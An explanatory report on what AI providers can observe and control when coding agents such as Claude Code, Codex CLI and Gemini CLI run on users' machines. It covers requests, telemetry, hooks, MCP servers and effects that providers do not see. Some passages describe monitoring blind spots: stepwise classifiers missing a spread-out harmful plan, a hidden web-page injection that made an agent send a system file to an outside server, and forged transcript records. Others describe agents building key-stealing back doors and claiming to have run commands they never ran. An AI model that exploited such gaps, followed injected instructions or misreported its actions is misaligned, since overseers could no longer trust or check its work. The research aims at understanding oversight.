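# What AI providers can see and control when their coding agents run on users' own machines

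## How a coding agent runs on a user's machine

A coding agent is software that carries out programming tasks from instructions in ordinary language. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands such as a test suite, and repeats these steps until the task looks finished. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Developers install these programs on their own computers and use them in the terminal, a text window for typing commands (CLI stands for command-line interface). The files are on the developer's computer and the commands run there, but the large language model behind the agent runs on servers that the provider operates or rents. The provider is the company that supplies the model and, in these three cases, also wrote the program.

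### Model, harness and machine

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. It needs a harness, a local program that sends requests to the model, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and sends back the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin ecosystem.

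Anthropic's *Glossary* likewise describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as "the model inside it". That phrase could mislead, because no part of the model is stored on the user's disk. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code runs locally and reaches the model over the network.

The agent acts through the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it can run any command that the user could, including build tools, package managers, scripts, and git, which tracks versions of code. Someone has to set any restrictions on what it can run.

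### One turn of the loop

The cycle that joins the three parts is the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a project. With the permission check added, the job runs like this:

1. The harness builds a request. It contains the user's sentence, standing instructions for the model, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The harness sends this to OpenAI's server.
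2. The server assembles a prompt from the request and runs the model on it. The output is a tool call, meaning a structured request that the harness do something. Here the call names the tool `shell` and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
3. The harness checks the tool call against the session's permission settings. It may run the command at once, put the question to the user, or refuse.
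4. The command runs on the user's machine, like any command the user might have typed.
5. The harness takes what the command printed, in this case the text of README.md, and adds it to the conversation as a tool result. Then it sends a new request containing the whole conversation so far.
6. The model's next output is either another tool call, which takes the harness back to step 3, or a message to the user, which ends the turn.

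A single prompt can set off a long series of requests. In Anthropic's example, a user types "fix the failing tests", and Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

The provider's servers do their work in step 2. In a local session, they cannot read the user's disk directly. They receive the text that the harness puts into requests in steps 1 and 5, which is the only way the user's files reach them.

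Codex sends the entire conversation again with every request. In a turn with 100 tool calls, the first tool result crosses the network 100 times unless the harness shortens the conversation. Bolin concedes that the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's interface has an option that would reduce this by letting the server store earlier responses. Codex doesn't use it, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers with zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store prompts and outputs after responding. A self-contained request doesn't require stored history, but a provider without such an agreement could still store the request.

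Every model has a context window, which limits how long the conversation can grow. The window is the maximum number of tokens (units of text, often fragments of words) that the model can use in one request, counting input and output together. When the conversation nears this limit, the harness compacts it. Claude Code first clears older tool outputs and then summarizes the conversation, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Codex has OpenAI's server compact the conversation and return a shorter list of items to continue from.

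OpenAI encrypts one item on that list, so the user can't read it. The harness also holds the model's reasoning from earlier steps as an encrypted block, which it sends back with the next request for the server to decrypt. Codex users therefore have parts of the conversation on their own machines that only OpenAI can read.

### Sessions, hooks and MCP servers

A session is one continuous run of the agent and usually contains many turns. In Claude Code, each session belongs to the folder where the user started it. The harness writes every message, tool call and tool result to a transcript, a plain text file under `~/.claude/projects/` on the user's disk. The transcript lets the user resume the session later or branch off a copy. This local file is separate from anything the provider stores.

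Users can add hooks to the loop. A hook is a command or other handler that the harness runs at a set moment, such as before a tool call or after a file edit. The model doesn't control whether a hook runs, so hooks suit rules that must hold every time. Anthropic also allows a hook to call a web address or another model, so a hook can send data to third parties. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had copied Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word, so the term applies to both products.

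An MCP server is a separate program or service that gives the agent extra tools, such as access to a database or to Slack, through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some MCP servers run on the user's machine as processes started by the harness, and others run on the internet. An MCP tool is listed for the model like any built-in tool, but the difference between them matters a lot for safety. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so an MCP server has to enforce its own limits.

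Two settings restrict what the agent can do. The permission mode decides which tool calls need approval and who or what gives it. The sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and the operating system or a container enforces those limits. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) treats instructions to the model as advisory and permissions, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as enforced, and considers confusion between these layers the most common cause of loss of control. Codex describes the sandbox to the model in a message and also applies it to the shell command, but only the applied sandbox would stop a command that the model should not have produced.

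### Three products and their licences

Claude Code came first. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced it as a limited research preview, and the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) covered the release on 24 February 2025. Anthropic said it wanted to understand how developers use Claude for coding in order to improve future models, so it had an interest in what users do with the harness from the start. Claude Code now comes with Anthropic's consumer and business plans, and it changes fast. The version number rose by 81 in the 81 days between two of Soldani's checks of his handbook, from 2.1.241 on 23 August 2026 to 2.1.322 on 12 November.

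OpenAI released Codex CLI as an open-source experiment on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It has since become a regular product, and OpenAI's *Codex CLI* documentation lists it as part of the ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code.

Google followed on 25 June 2025 with Gemini CLI, also under Apache 2.0. At launch, anyone with a personal Google account could make 60 model requests a minute and 1,000 a day for free (Mullen and Salva, 2025, *Gemini CLI*). *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) gave 18 June 2026 as the date Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra, and Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that logging in with a Google account no longer works. Organisations with a Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licence keep their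 access, as does anyone with a paid API key, a credential for billing model requests by use. Google directs everyone else to a successor, Antigravity CLI.

Anthropic has not published Claude Code's source under an open licence, unlike the makers of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, as Willison pointed out when Gemini CLI appeared. Barbaste and colleagues had to work from an unofficial copy of the code that was in circulation, and they report that another researcher left Claude Code out of a similar study because its source was not published. Outsiders can read the code of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI to see what the programs collect and send, but for Claude Code they have to rely on Anthropic's documentation, the unofficial copy, or monitoring the program's network traffic.

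An open licence covers the harness but not the provider's servers, which remain closed, so it does not guarantee a working product. All of Gemini CLI's code remained free to copy after 18 June 2026, but individual users lost the service because Google's servers stopped answering their requests.

### Local sessions and cloud sessions

Everything so far describes a local session, in which the harness and the commands run on the user's machine. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell cloud sessions under nearly the same names, in which the provider normally runs the commands too. When a user starts Claude Code on the web, Anthropic clones the project's repository (its files and their history) into a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. All outbound traffic from that machine passes through a proxy, which logs it for audit and guards against abuse. On 16 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a cloud version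 that gave each agent its own container, loaded with the user's code and without internet access.

A provider could observe more in a cloud session, because it operates the computer that stores the files and runs the commands. In a local session, it receives only the requests and whatever else the harness sends.

Users can't reliably tell from a product's name whether a session is local or in the cloud. Remote Control, a feature of Claude Code, lets someone steer a session from a phone through Anthropic's website, but the session counts as local because the files and execution stay on the user's own machine. A user can also send a task from the terminal to the cloud with `--cloud` and fetch a cloud session back with `/teleport`. Organisations can run "cloud" sessions on their own infrastructure.

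Antigravity CLI may run more of the agent's loop on Google's servers. Lyalin and Mullen advertise a platform with a "server-side harness", but they do not explain in their announcement which parts of the loop run on those servers. If the harness itself runs there, Google controls more of the loop even when the commands run on the user's machine.

### The provider's two roles

When someone uses Claude Code in the ordinary way, Anthropic supplies the model, so its servers receive the requests and produce the tool calls. Anthropic also writes the harness, the program on the user's machine, so it decides what the harness puts into a request, what else the harness sends to Anthropic, and which actions the harness allows by default.

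The harness and the server each determine part of the prompt. In Codex, Bolin explains, the harness supplies the tool list and the instructions. The server sets the order of the opening items and controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. That system message does not appear in the harness's open-source code.

The model provider is often not the developer of the agent software. Cursor, Cognition and Replit, which Anthropic named in its February 2025 announcement as companies working with Claude, build their own coding products. Barbaste and colleagues also examined independent open-source harnesses, including Aider, OpenCode and OpenHands. When one of these products or harnesses calls Claude, Anthropic receives the requests, but someone else wrote the software on the user's machine.

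A user of Codex CLI can change the address to which it sends requests to that of any server that supports the interface the program uses, so InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the program as independent of any particular model. When the user chooses a server that OpenAI doesn't run, OpenAI's code still runs on the user's machine, but another company or the user's own server receives the prompts and tool results.

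Other arrangements are harder to classify. Claude Code can reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, which puts another company between the harness and Anthropic. Software firms can build Claude Code's loop into their own applications with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a developer's kit that normally includes a copy of the Claude Code program, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. People who use such an application may be running Anthropic's harness under another company's name. OpenHands can also run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI beneath its own interface.

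"The provider" can therefore mean the company that receives the requests, the company that wrote the local program, or both. This report covers what each role lets the company see of a user's work and what it lets the company change.

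## What the provider learns from requests to its model

The company that runs the model receives everything the harness puts into a request, and most of that is text the user never typed. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a sample Claude Code session with representative token counts. The user's first prompt, a sentence about a login bug, is 45 tokens long. The harness has already loaded about 7,850 tokens of other material, and it sends both to Anthropic.

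### The contents of a request

Claude Code arranges each request in three layers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*. The first is the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions and tool definitions, followed by project context and then the conversation so far.

Anthropic wrote the standing instructions, so it learns little from receiving them back. The list of tools is more informative, because it includes tools from any MCP servers the user has connected. If a tool is named after a company's billing database, the provider can infer that the user probably has access to that database. Claude Code normally sends only the names of these tools until the model needs one. The Codex request that Bolin prints includes the full description and parameters of a weather tool from the user's configuration.

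The request also describes the machine. Claude Code includes the current folder, the operating system and its version, the shell, and whether the folder is a git repository. If it is, Claude Code adds the branch, the status (which lists changed files) and recent commits. Codex sends the current folder and the shell. The folder's path alone can identify the user. In Bolin's example, it is `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, which contains his account name.

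Codex's message describing the sandbox also lists the folders the model may write to and the cases in which it should ask for permission. If the user changes the approval mode partway through, Codex adds a message with the new setting. OpenAI therefore receives the user's permission settings in ordinary requests to the model, separately from any telemetry.

Project context comes from instruction files. In Claude Code the main one is CLAUDE.md, where a team records its conventions, build commands and notes on architecture. A second CLAUDE.md in the user's home folder holds personal preferences for all projects. The harness also loads "auto memory", a file of notes that Claude made in earlier sessions, such as build commands it learned and mistakes to avoid. Information from old sessions can therefore reach the provider again in the first request of a new one. The harness sends all of this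 to the provider without the user or the model choosing to open a file.

The conversation layer contains the user's prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and the tool results. The provider's servers produced the replies and tool calls, so most of the new information about the user's work comes from the tool results, which include file contents, search matches and command output. In its data-usage documentation, Anthropic says the data that local Claude Code sends includes "all user prompts and model outputs". That phrase does not mention tool results, but the caching documentation lists them explicitly.

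The terminal doesn't reliably show how much Claude Code sends to the provider. In Anthropic's sample session, the user sees a single line showing that Claude has read `auth.ts`, but the request contains all 2,400 tokens of the file. When the tests run, the user sees the pass count, while the provider receives 1,200 tokens of output. If a user runs a command with `!` in front, Claude Code includes both the command and its output in the next message. Ordinary output from a successful hook stays in a local debug log, but text that the hook returns in the `additionalContext` field goes to the model.

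### A failing test, request by request

Suppose a user types "fix the failing token refresh test". The agent searches the project, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests. The table shows the job across six requests. The sizes come from Anthropic's sample session, which this example shortens. They exclude the model's brief calls for searches, reads and test runs.

| Request | New text the provider receives | What the provider can infer | The model's reply |
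|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Startup material (7,850 tokens) and the prompt (45) | What the project is, how the team works, and that a test of token refresh fails | Search for `refreshToken` |
| 2 | Matching lines and the names of their files (600) | Which parts of the project handle token refresh | Read `auth.test.ts` |
| 3 | The text of `auth.test.ts` (1,600) | What the developers expect the code to do | Read `auth.ts` |
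| 4 | The text of `auth.ts` (2,400) | How the login code works, where the bug is, and any other weakness in the file | Edit `auth.ts` |
| 5 | Confirmation of the edit (400, counting the edit itself) | That the user or the settings allowed the edit, and what the file now contains | Run `npm test` |
| 6 | The test output (1,200) | Whether the fix worked, and what other tests the project has | A closing message to the user |

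By request 5 the provider has the original `auth.ts` and its model's edit, so it could work out the new version without receiving the file again. It can also time the gap between the fifth reply and the sixth request, which covers the test run and any wait for the user's approval, but it could not separate the two from timing alone. After the sixth reply the user may commit the fix or discard it, and the provider learns which only if a later request includes evidence of it.

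In general, as in the example, the provider receives the files that the agent reads but need not receive the rest. The harness does not need to upload the project in advance. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied searches code with vector embeddings. That method first converts the files into lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning, which could involve sending the whole codebase to a server, depending on where the conversion takes place. The harnesses instead use text search, file-name patterns and similar tools. In the example, the search program may go through thousands of files on the user's disk, but only the matching lines go into request 2.

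The provider may receive parts of files that the agent never opens, because a search can return lines from them and an error message can quote them. The agent can also process a file without the provider receiving its contents. If the agent runs a script that processes a customer list and prints only the number of rows, the provider receives the script's command and the number, but not the list. Files could also reach the provider outside model requests, because nothing about the agent loop stops a harness from uploading them by another route.

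Users can see which files the agent sent to the provider by checking the local transcript, which records the tool results. Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent can start, have their own transcripts.

### Sending earlier turns again

The model retains nothing between requests, so it needs the earlier conversation each time. If the harness sends everything again, the six requests in the example grow from about 7,900 tokens to about 14,100. They total roughly 66,000 tokens, nearly five times the amount of distinct text. The provider learns nothing new from the repetition, but it makes each late request a record of the whole job. Anyone with only request 6 could read the prompt, both files, the edit and the test output.

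Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider's server keeps the results of processing the beginning of a request and reuses them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache lasts five minutes by default, renewed with each use, with a paid option of one hour. Claude Code still sends the full text every time, so caching doesn't reduce what the provider receives. The company that serves the model holds the cache, and this may be Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic.

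Bolin's January 2026 account of full re-sending no longer describes most Codex traffic. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, report that Codex moved most of its requests to a connection that stays open while the agent works. The server keeps the earlier inputs, outputs and tool definitions in memory, so the harness sends only the new items and the identifier of the previous response. InfoQ puts the identifier at about 60 bytes and the new tool output at typically 1 to 3 kilobytes. In its comparison, the older method was sending nearly ten times as much data per request by the ninth turn.

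In the failing-test example, request 6 would then consist of little more than the test output. OpenAI would still know as much as before, because its server combines the new text with what it already holds. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documentation says that the server keeps this state only in memory, which makes the method compatible with zero data retention. If the state is no longer in memory and the customer has not allowed storage, the server returns an error and the client has to send the full conversation again.

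The change also affects monitoring. Yu and Nathan say that some of the speed gains come from having some of OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that flag suspect content, process only new input instead of the full history each time. They don't say which classifiers these are, or whether others still examine the whole conversation. A classifier that looks at one step at a time could miss a harmful plan spread over twenty harmless-looking steps, unless it keeps information from earlier steps. OpenAI's server still has the full conversation available.

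### Cuts, summaries and subagents

A harness can reduce what the provider receives by cutting text before it leaves the machine. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its memory file, whichever comes first. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a default limit of 32 KiB for project instructions in Codex. Neither limit applies to command output, but if a harness shortens a long test log before sending it, the provider doesn't receive the missing part in that request. Text that a hook returns to Claude, however, enters the conversation uncut.

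When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it first sends the model the whole history again, with an added instruction to summarize it. Later requests are shorter, but the provider has already received every line that the summary leaves out. Anthropic explains that immediately after compaction, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the files that Claude has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code sends only its path. For shorter files, it sends the current contents, so the provider may receive a newer version than the one it had.

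Similarly, when a conversation contains too many images or PDFs for one request, Claude Code drops a batch of the oldest from later requests, but the provider has already received them.

Subagents keep material out of the main conversation, but the provider still receives it. In Anthropic's sample session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files about session timeouts and returns a 420-token answer. The subagent also works by sending requests to a model, and those requests contain the files. The provider therefore receives two conversations, and the main one includes the answer but not the files. Soldani warns that a carelessly created subagent can inherit the conversation it was supposed to check independently. Its requests then include that earlier history too.

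### Linking requests into sessions

A request normally comes with a credential, so the provider can tell which account sent it. It is harder to tell which requests belong to the same piece of work. Re-sent history helps, because a later request contains the earlier steps. But one session can produce several separate histories, because compaction replaces the old text with a summary, a subagent starts its own conversation, and a user can rewind to an earlier point and continue differently.

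A provider can misjudge a request if it can't link it to related requests. For example, a subagent might receive the task "list every place where this program handles passwords". Alone, the request might look like preparation for a theft. It looks routine if the provider can connect it to a main conversation in which a developer asked for a security review of her own code. The provider can also overlook a problem when each request looks innocent and only the sequence is worrying.

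The harness's developer is well placed to make these links. The harness starts the subagents and carries out the compaction, so its developer can have it put the same session label on all the resulting requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company can follow entire workflows in Claude Code because the product is its own. On the public API, through which other developers' software calls Claude, Anthropic has "no reliable way" to group independent requests into sessions. When an independent harness sends Claude a file, Anthropic receives the same text it would from Claude Code, but it may not know which other requests belong to the same session.

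When a request to OpenAI's interface includes the identifier of the previous response, OpenAI can link the two, regardless of who wrote the harness. It can link requests this way only within a single chain. A harness that uses OpenAI's separate compaction service has to start a new chain afterwards, without an identifier.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's autonomy study, published on 18 February 2026, shows what a provider can do with each kind of data. The study used interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Anthropic used Claude to classify the material and grouped the results. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

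Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic argues that better models alone can't explain the rise, because it continued smoothly across model releases. But the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so the later figures describe a different mix of people and projects.

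Anthropic also compared users by experience, which requires linking many sessions to one account. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching Claude work and interrupting it. It acknowledges that experienced users may just be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also sends Anthropic usage metrics, so these figures may not come from model requests alone.

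In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 human interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time. A provider needs the surrounding conversation, not just a count of interruptions, to determine why people stepped in.

In a later report, Anthropic used session data to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

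The public API sample covered thousands of customers but allowed shallower conclusions. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Claude classified 73% of all the calls as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Agents that make many calls also appear more often in the sample, so the percentages describe tool calls, not customers or products.

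For each sampled call, Claude could read the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. The researchers could not see what happened afterwards or reconstruct the longer sequence of actions. They also could not see a customer's other software, so an agent that appeared to act alone might have had a person reviewing its work later.

One of the highest-risk groups of calls consisted of attempts to build hidden back doors that steal API keys, disguised as normal development work. Anthropic believes that many of these were security evaluations, but it could not tell tests from real deployments. It also could not tell whether anyone executed the financial trades that Claude ordered.

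## What happens on the machine that the provider does not see

A shell command goes through four stages. First, the model requests a command. Second, the machine runs a command, usually the one requested. Third, the command has effects, such as new files, new processes or messages to other computers. Fourth, the harness sends back a tool result, normally the text the command printed. The provider's servers generate the request and receive the result, but the second and third stages take place on the user's machine.

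*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how evidence of an agent's actions is split between the agent software and the operating system. A monitor inside the agent software might record a successful call to run a script, while a monitor in the operating system records a shell process writing to a file. Neither record is enough to tell whether the user wanted that file.

### "42 tests passed"

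Suppose an agent is working on the website of a small online shop and asks to run `npm test`. In a JavaScript project, this command runs whatever test script is in the project's `package.json` file. Here the script starts a temporary database and four worker processes that split the tests. The workers save converted copies of the source files in a cache folder to speed up the next run. One test places a pretend order with a payment company's test service. At the end, the script shuts down the database and prints one line, "42 tests passed".

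The provider receives that line. It already has the command, because its model wrote it. It doesn't receive a list of the processes, the cached files or the exchange with the payment company.

The provider could infer much of this if the agent had opened `package.json` and the test files earlier, since they name the database and the payment service. But the actual run may differ from what those files describe. For example, some test suites skip a test when the network is down and still finish without an error.

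The provider could collect more by changing the harness. Because the harness starts the shell, it could record which processes the shell starts and compare the project's files before and after a command runs. Zheng and colleagues built a Linux monitor that records much more. It uses eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system, to record the processes the agent starts, their child processes, the files they open, and the connections they make. The monitor also captures the agent's exchange with the model in readable form. It links the two records by which process started which, by timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's reply), or by a file name or command that appears in both.

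In three jobs with Claude Code, the monitor lengthened the running time by only 2.9% on average, ranging from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code. The code-writing job took about 23 seconds, and Zheng and colleagues ran it only three times with the monitor and three times without it, so the difference of about one second could also come from variation in the model's response time.

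In one of their cases, six Claude Code agents were developing software in the same repository, and the front-end and testing agents sometimes delayed each other because they needed the same locked files. The monitor traced this across 3,153 events. Someone with only the tool results might have seen slow commands and retries without an obvious cause.

A provider could not just copy this method into its harness, because loading eBPF programs normally requires administrator rights and a coding agent usually runs with an ordinary user's rights. Even with complete records from the machine, the provider would learn that the tests contacted the payment company, but not what the company's server did with the pretend order.

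The same three possibilities apply to other unseen activity: the provider may be able to infer it from the requests it already receives, may be able to collect it by changing the harness, or may have no way to know about it. Providers do not necessarily collect everything they could.

### Effects that print nothing

Many commands print nothing when they succeed. If the agent runs `rm old-report.txt` and gets no output, the provider can infer that the file is gone. But `make clean` deletes whatever the project's build file lists, so the provider can infer less about what was deleted unless the agent has read the build file.

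Claude Code keeps only a partial local record of such changes. It saves checkpoints, which are earlier versions of files that let the user undo the agent's work. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, checkpoints cover changes made through the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. Anthropic warns that a rewind can't undo changes made by shell commands. Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of the documentation, gives the examples of `rm`, `mv` and `cp`, which delete, move and copy files. The transcript would contain these commands, but Claude Code has no saved copy of the file that `rm` deleted.

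A modified harness could fill part of this gap by comparing files before and after each command. If it compared only the project folder, it would miss changes elsewhere on the disk. Processes are harder to catch than file changes because many last only a moment. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took repeated snapshots of running processes while agents read files. They found Claude Code starts a short-lived helper process for every file it reads, even plain text, and their snapshots missed one of fifteen of these helpers.

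### Background processes

Web developers often leave a development server running, a program that shows the current version of a site in the browser. When the agent starts one, its tool call can include a field that makes the harness run the command in the background. The provider has a record of that call. The server then writes its messages to a log on the user's machine, and the provider receives them only if a later tool result includes them. If the user spends an hour clicking through a new checkout page, the provider may receive nothing about it.

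The harness has more information than it puts into model requests. According to a Scripps AI Enablement guide that cites Claude Code's May 2026 changelog, a hook can receive data on background tasks and the session's scheduled jobs when the agent finishes responding. Anthropic could have the harness report this data.

Soldani points out that plugins can also start background processes. The model doesn't request these processes, so they may not appear in the model traffic. The provider would have to collect information about them through the harness, which loads the plugin.

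### After the session

Suppose the agent writes a script that emails invoices, and the user runs it on the first of every month. The provider has the text of the script but does not learn whether the user ran it, which customers were on the list, or whether the emails arrived. The harness can't record any of this when it is no longer running, so the provider would have to leave another program on the machine to record it, which would be a much bigger step than adding a measurement to the harness. Without such a program, the provider can find out only if some evidence reaches it later, such as when the user returns and pastes in an error from the April run.

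A provider that sees an agent schedule a task cannot conclude that the task ever ran. Li and colleagues used Claude Code in headless mode, which runs the harness without its interactive interface. They found that a scheduled task was still there after they resumed the session, but it did not run within 200 seconds of its due time.

Users also edit the files themselves. A developer may accept the agent's new function and later rewrite half of it by hand. According to Claude Almanac, Claude Code's checkpoints don't track manual changes made outside the program. Anthropic could collect some of these edits, because the harness can already watch for them. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists a `FileChanged` event, which fires when a file the user has chosen to watch changes on disk.

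In ordinary use, the provider is most likely to learn of a manual edit when the agent next reads the file. Li and colleagues tested a related case by changing a file after the agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. They first replaced the model with a fixed script to test the harness alone. Claude Code's file-writing tool rejected the outdated write, while the tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the change. With a real model, all 99 valid runs kept the change, because the model either read the file again or only added to it. When the model reads the file again, the changed text is sent to the provider in a tool result.

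The provider often cannot tell why a developer made an edit. The developer may have rewritten a function because it was wrong or because a client had changed her mind, and there may be no record of the reason.

### Hooks and MCP servers

At the second stage, a hook can make the command that runs differ from the one the model requested. Before a tool call, the harness sends the hook a description of the call. The description in Anthropic's example includes the command `npm test`, a two-minute time limit, the current folder, the permission mode and the location of the transcript. The hook can let the call through, block it and give the model a reason, or change it. jaan.to, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's reference, documents a field called `updatedInput` for changing the call. Its example sets the command to `npm run lint`, which in many projects checks code style.

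A hook that runs after a tool call can change the call's effects. Many teams use a formatter to tidy the layout of their code, and one of Anthropic's example hooks runs one after every edit. With such a hook, the provider's reconstruction of `auth.ts` in the earlier token-refresh job would be slightly wrong. A hook can also run when a session ends, perhaps to delete temporary files, and there may be no later request that would show the deletion to the provider.

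The provider can infer what a hook does if the agent reads the settings file that defines it. This is plausible because teams can store that file in the project's repository. Some hook output reaches the provider anyway, including plain text that a hook prints when the user submits a prompt. A modified harness could also send the provider the local debug log, which contains most of the other output. But if the hook sends its data to a web address, the harness can record only the request and the response.

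MCP servers also do much of their work where the provider can't see it. Suppose the agent calls a tool named `create_ticket` and gets back "Ticket 318 created". The server may have looked up the project in a database, assigned the ticket to a colleague and emailed her. The provider receives only the tool call and the reply, though it might guess the rest from the tool's description. If the server runs on the user's machine, a changed harness could record some of its activity, because the harness started it. If the server runs on a computer elsewhere on the internet, the harness has no access to that computer, and only the server's operator could say what happened there.

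An MCP server can also request input from the user during a tool call. For example, a ticket system might request the name of the department that should pay. Claude Code shows the request to the user and sends the answer back to the server. This exchange is between the harness and the server, so the model's provider need not receive the answer.

### Purpose and ownership

Some facts about a command are not on the machine. Suppose the agent deletes last year's orders from a database called `shop3`. The database could be the live one or a practice copy that the developer fills with invented customers. It might belong to her employer or to a client. She may have permission to delete the records, or only believe that she does.

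The provider might infer some of this. The project's instruction file may identify `shop3` as a practice copy, and a user who asks for a backup first probably has real data. A modified harness could prompt the user to confirm who owns a system, but the provider would be relying on her answer and could not check an agreement she made with a client over the phone.

More detailed records from the machine don't show why an agent acted. Zheng and colleagues note that system events look the same when an agent writes an ordinary data-analysis script and when a compromised agent writes a harmful program. To tell these cases apart, they gave a second model the combined record of model text and system events. In their test, a web page contained hidden instructions that made the agent send a system file to an outside server when it was supposed to be building a program. The monitor condensed 521 events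 into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task.

That is a good result, but it comes from a single staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. The method also depends on comparing the agent's actions with a stated task. If a user asks the agent to delete last year's orders and it does, the method finds no mismatch, even if the user had no right to delete them.

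### Why a tool result is only a report

A tool result passes through several programs on the user's machine before it reaches the provider. For example, a test program prints a line, the shell passes it on, and the harness puts it into a request. According to Scripps AI Enablement, hooks that run after a tool call can replace the output of any tool. A clinic might use such a hook to remove patients' names from a log before the model receives it, and the provider would then receive only the edited log.

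The user controls all of these programs. Most tool results are presumably accurate, since users want their agents to work and an agent with false information works badly. But the provider can't inspect the machine to confirm a result independently. It could add more reporting to the harness, but those reports would come from the same machine, which the user controls.

Tool output can mislead even when the user is honest. A test suite can correctly print "42 tests passed" when someone has disabled the six tests that fail. In their experiments, Li and colleagues saw a tool print "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run. They therefore judged every result by the state of the machine, in their case a container, rather than by the tools' output.

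In another experiment, a tool gave agents the wrong time, and they accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs with the correct time, they used the correct date. A wrong date in a written note had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked it with the `date` command. But `date` is also a program on the user's machine, so the agents were checking one local report against another.

Earlier parts of a conversation can have the same weakness. When a user resumes a session, the harness rebuilds the conversation from the transcript on disk. Li and colleagues added an invented record to saved transcripts in 24 runs across the three harnesses, and every time the harness loaded the record as a message from the user. The harnesses checked the record's format but not where it came from.

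The agent's closing message is even less direct evidence of what happened on the machine. Soldani advises users to trust observed evidence over an agent's closing statement, and Li and colleagues note that an agent can claim to have run a command that it never ran. The provider is fairly well placed to catch this error because its own servers produce the tool calls. If the agent says it ran the tests but there is no matching tool call, something is wrong. If there is a matching call, the provider knows that its model requested the tests, and it has the results the machine reported.

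The provider would need a source outside the user's control to confirm an effect. For example, the payment company's records could show whether the pretend order arrived, but the provider has no general right to see them. In a cloud session, the provider runs the machine and could check it directly.

### Testing the stop command

The harness can also send a false report because its own records are wrong. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each harness to stop a background task by whatever means it offered. They ran each harness five times, each time in a fresh container without internet access. A script replaced the model and issued the harness's own tool calls, so that a model's choices could not affect the outcome. The researchers inspected the container to see whether the task had stopped.

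| Harness | How it stops a task | What happened to the process |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | A tool called TaskStop, which reported success | It kept running |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | Ctrl-C, sent to the task's terminal session | It stopped |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | No stop tool, only a list of background processes | There was no stop to test |

To start a development server, a harness may start a shell, which starts the server. If the harness records only the shell's identification number, it can end the shell and leave the server running. Li and colleagues found that the surviving process in Claude Code had passed to `init`, the operating system's first process, which takes over processes whose parent has ended. Gemini CLI's identification numbers also refer to the shell, not the process inside it.

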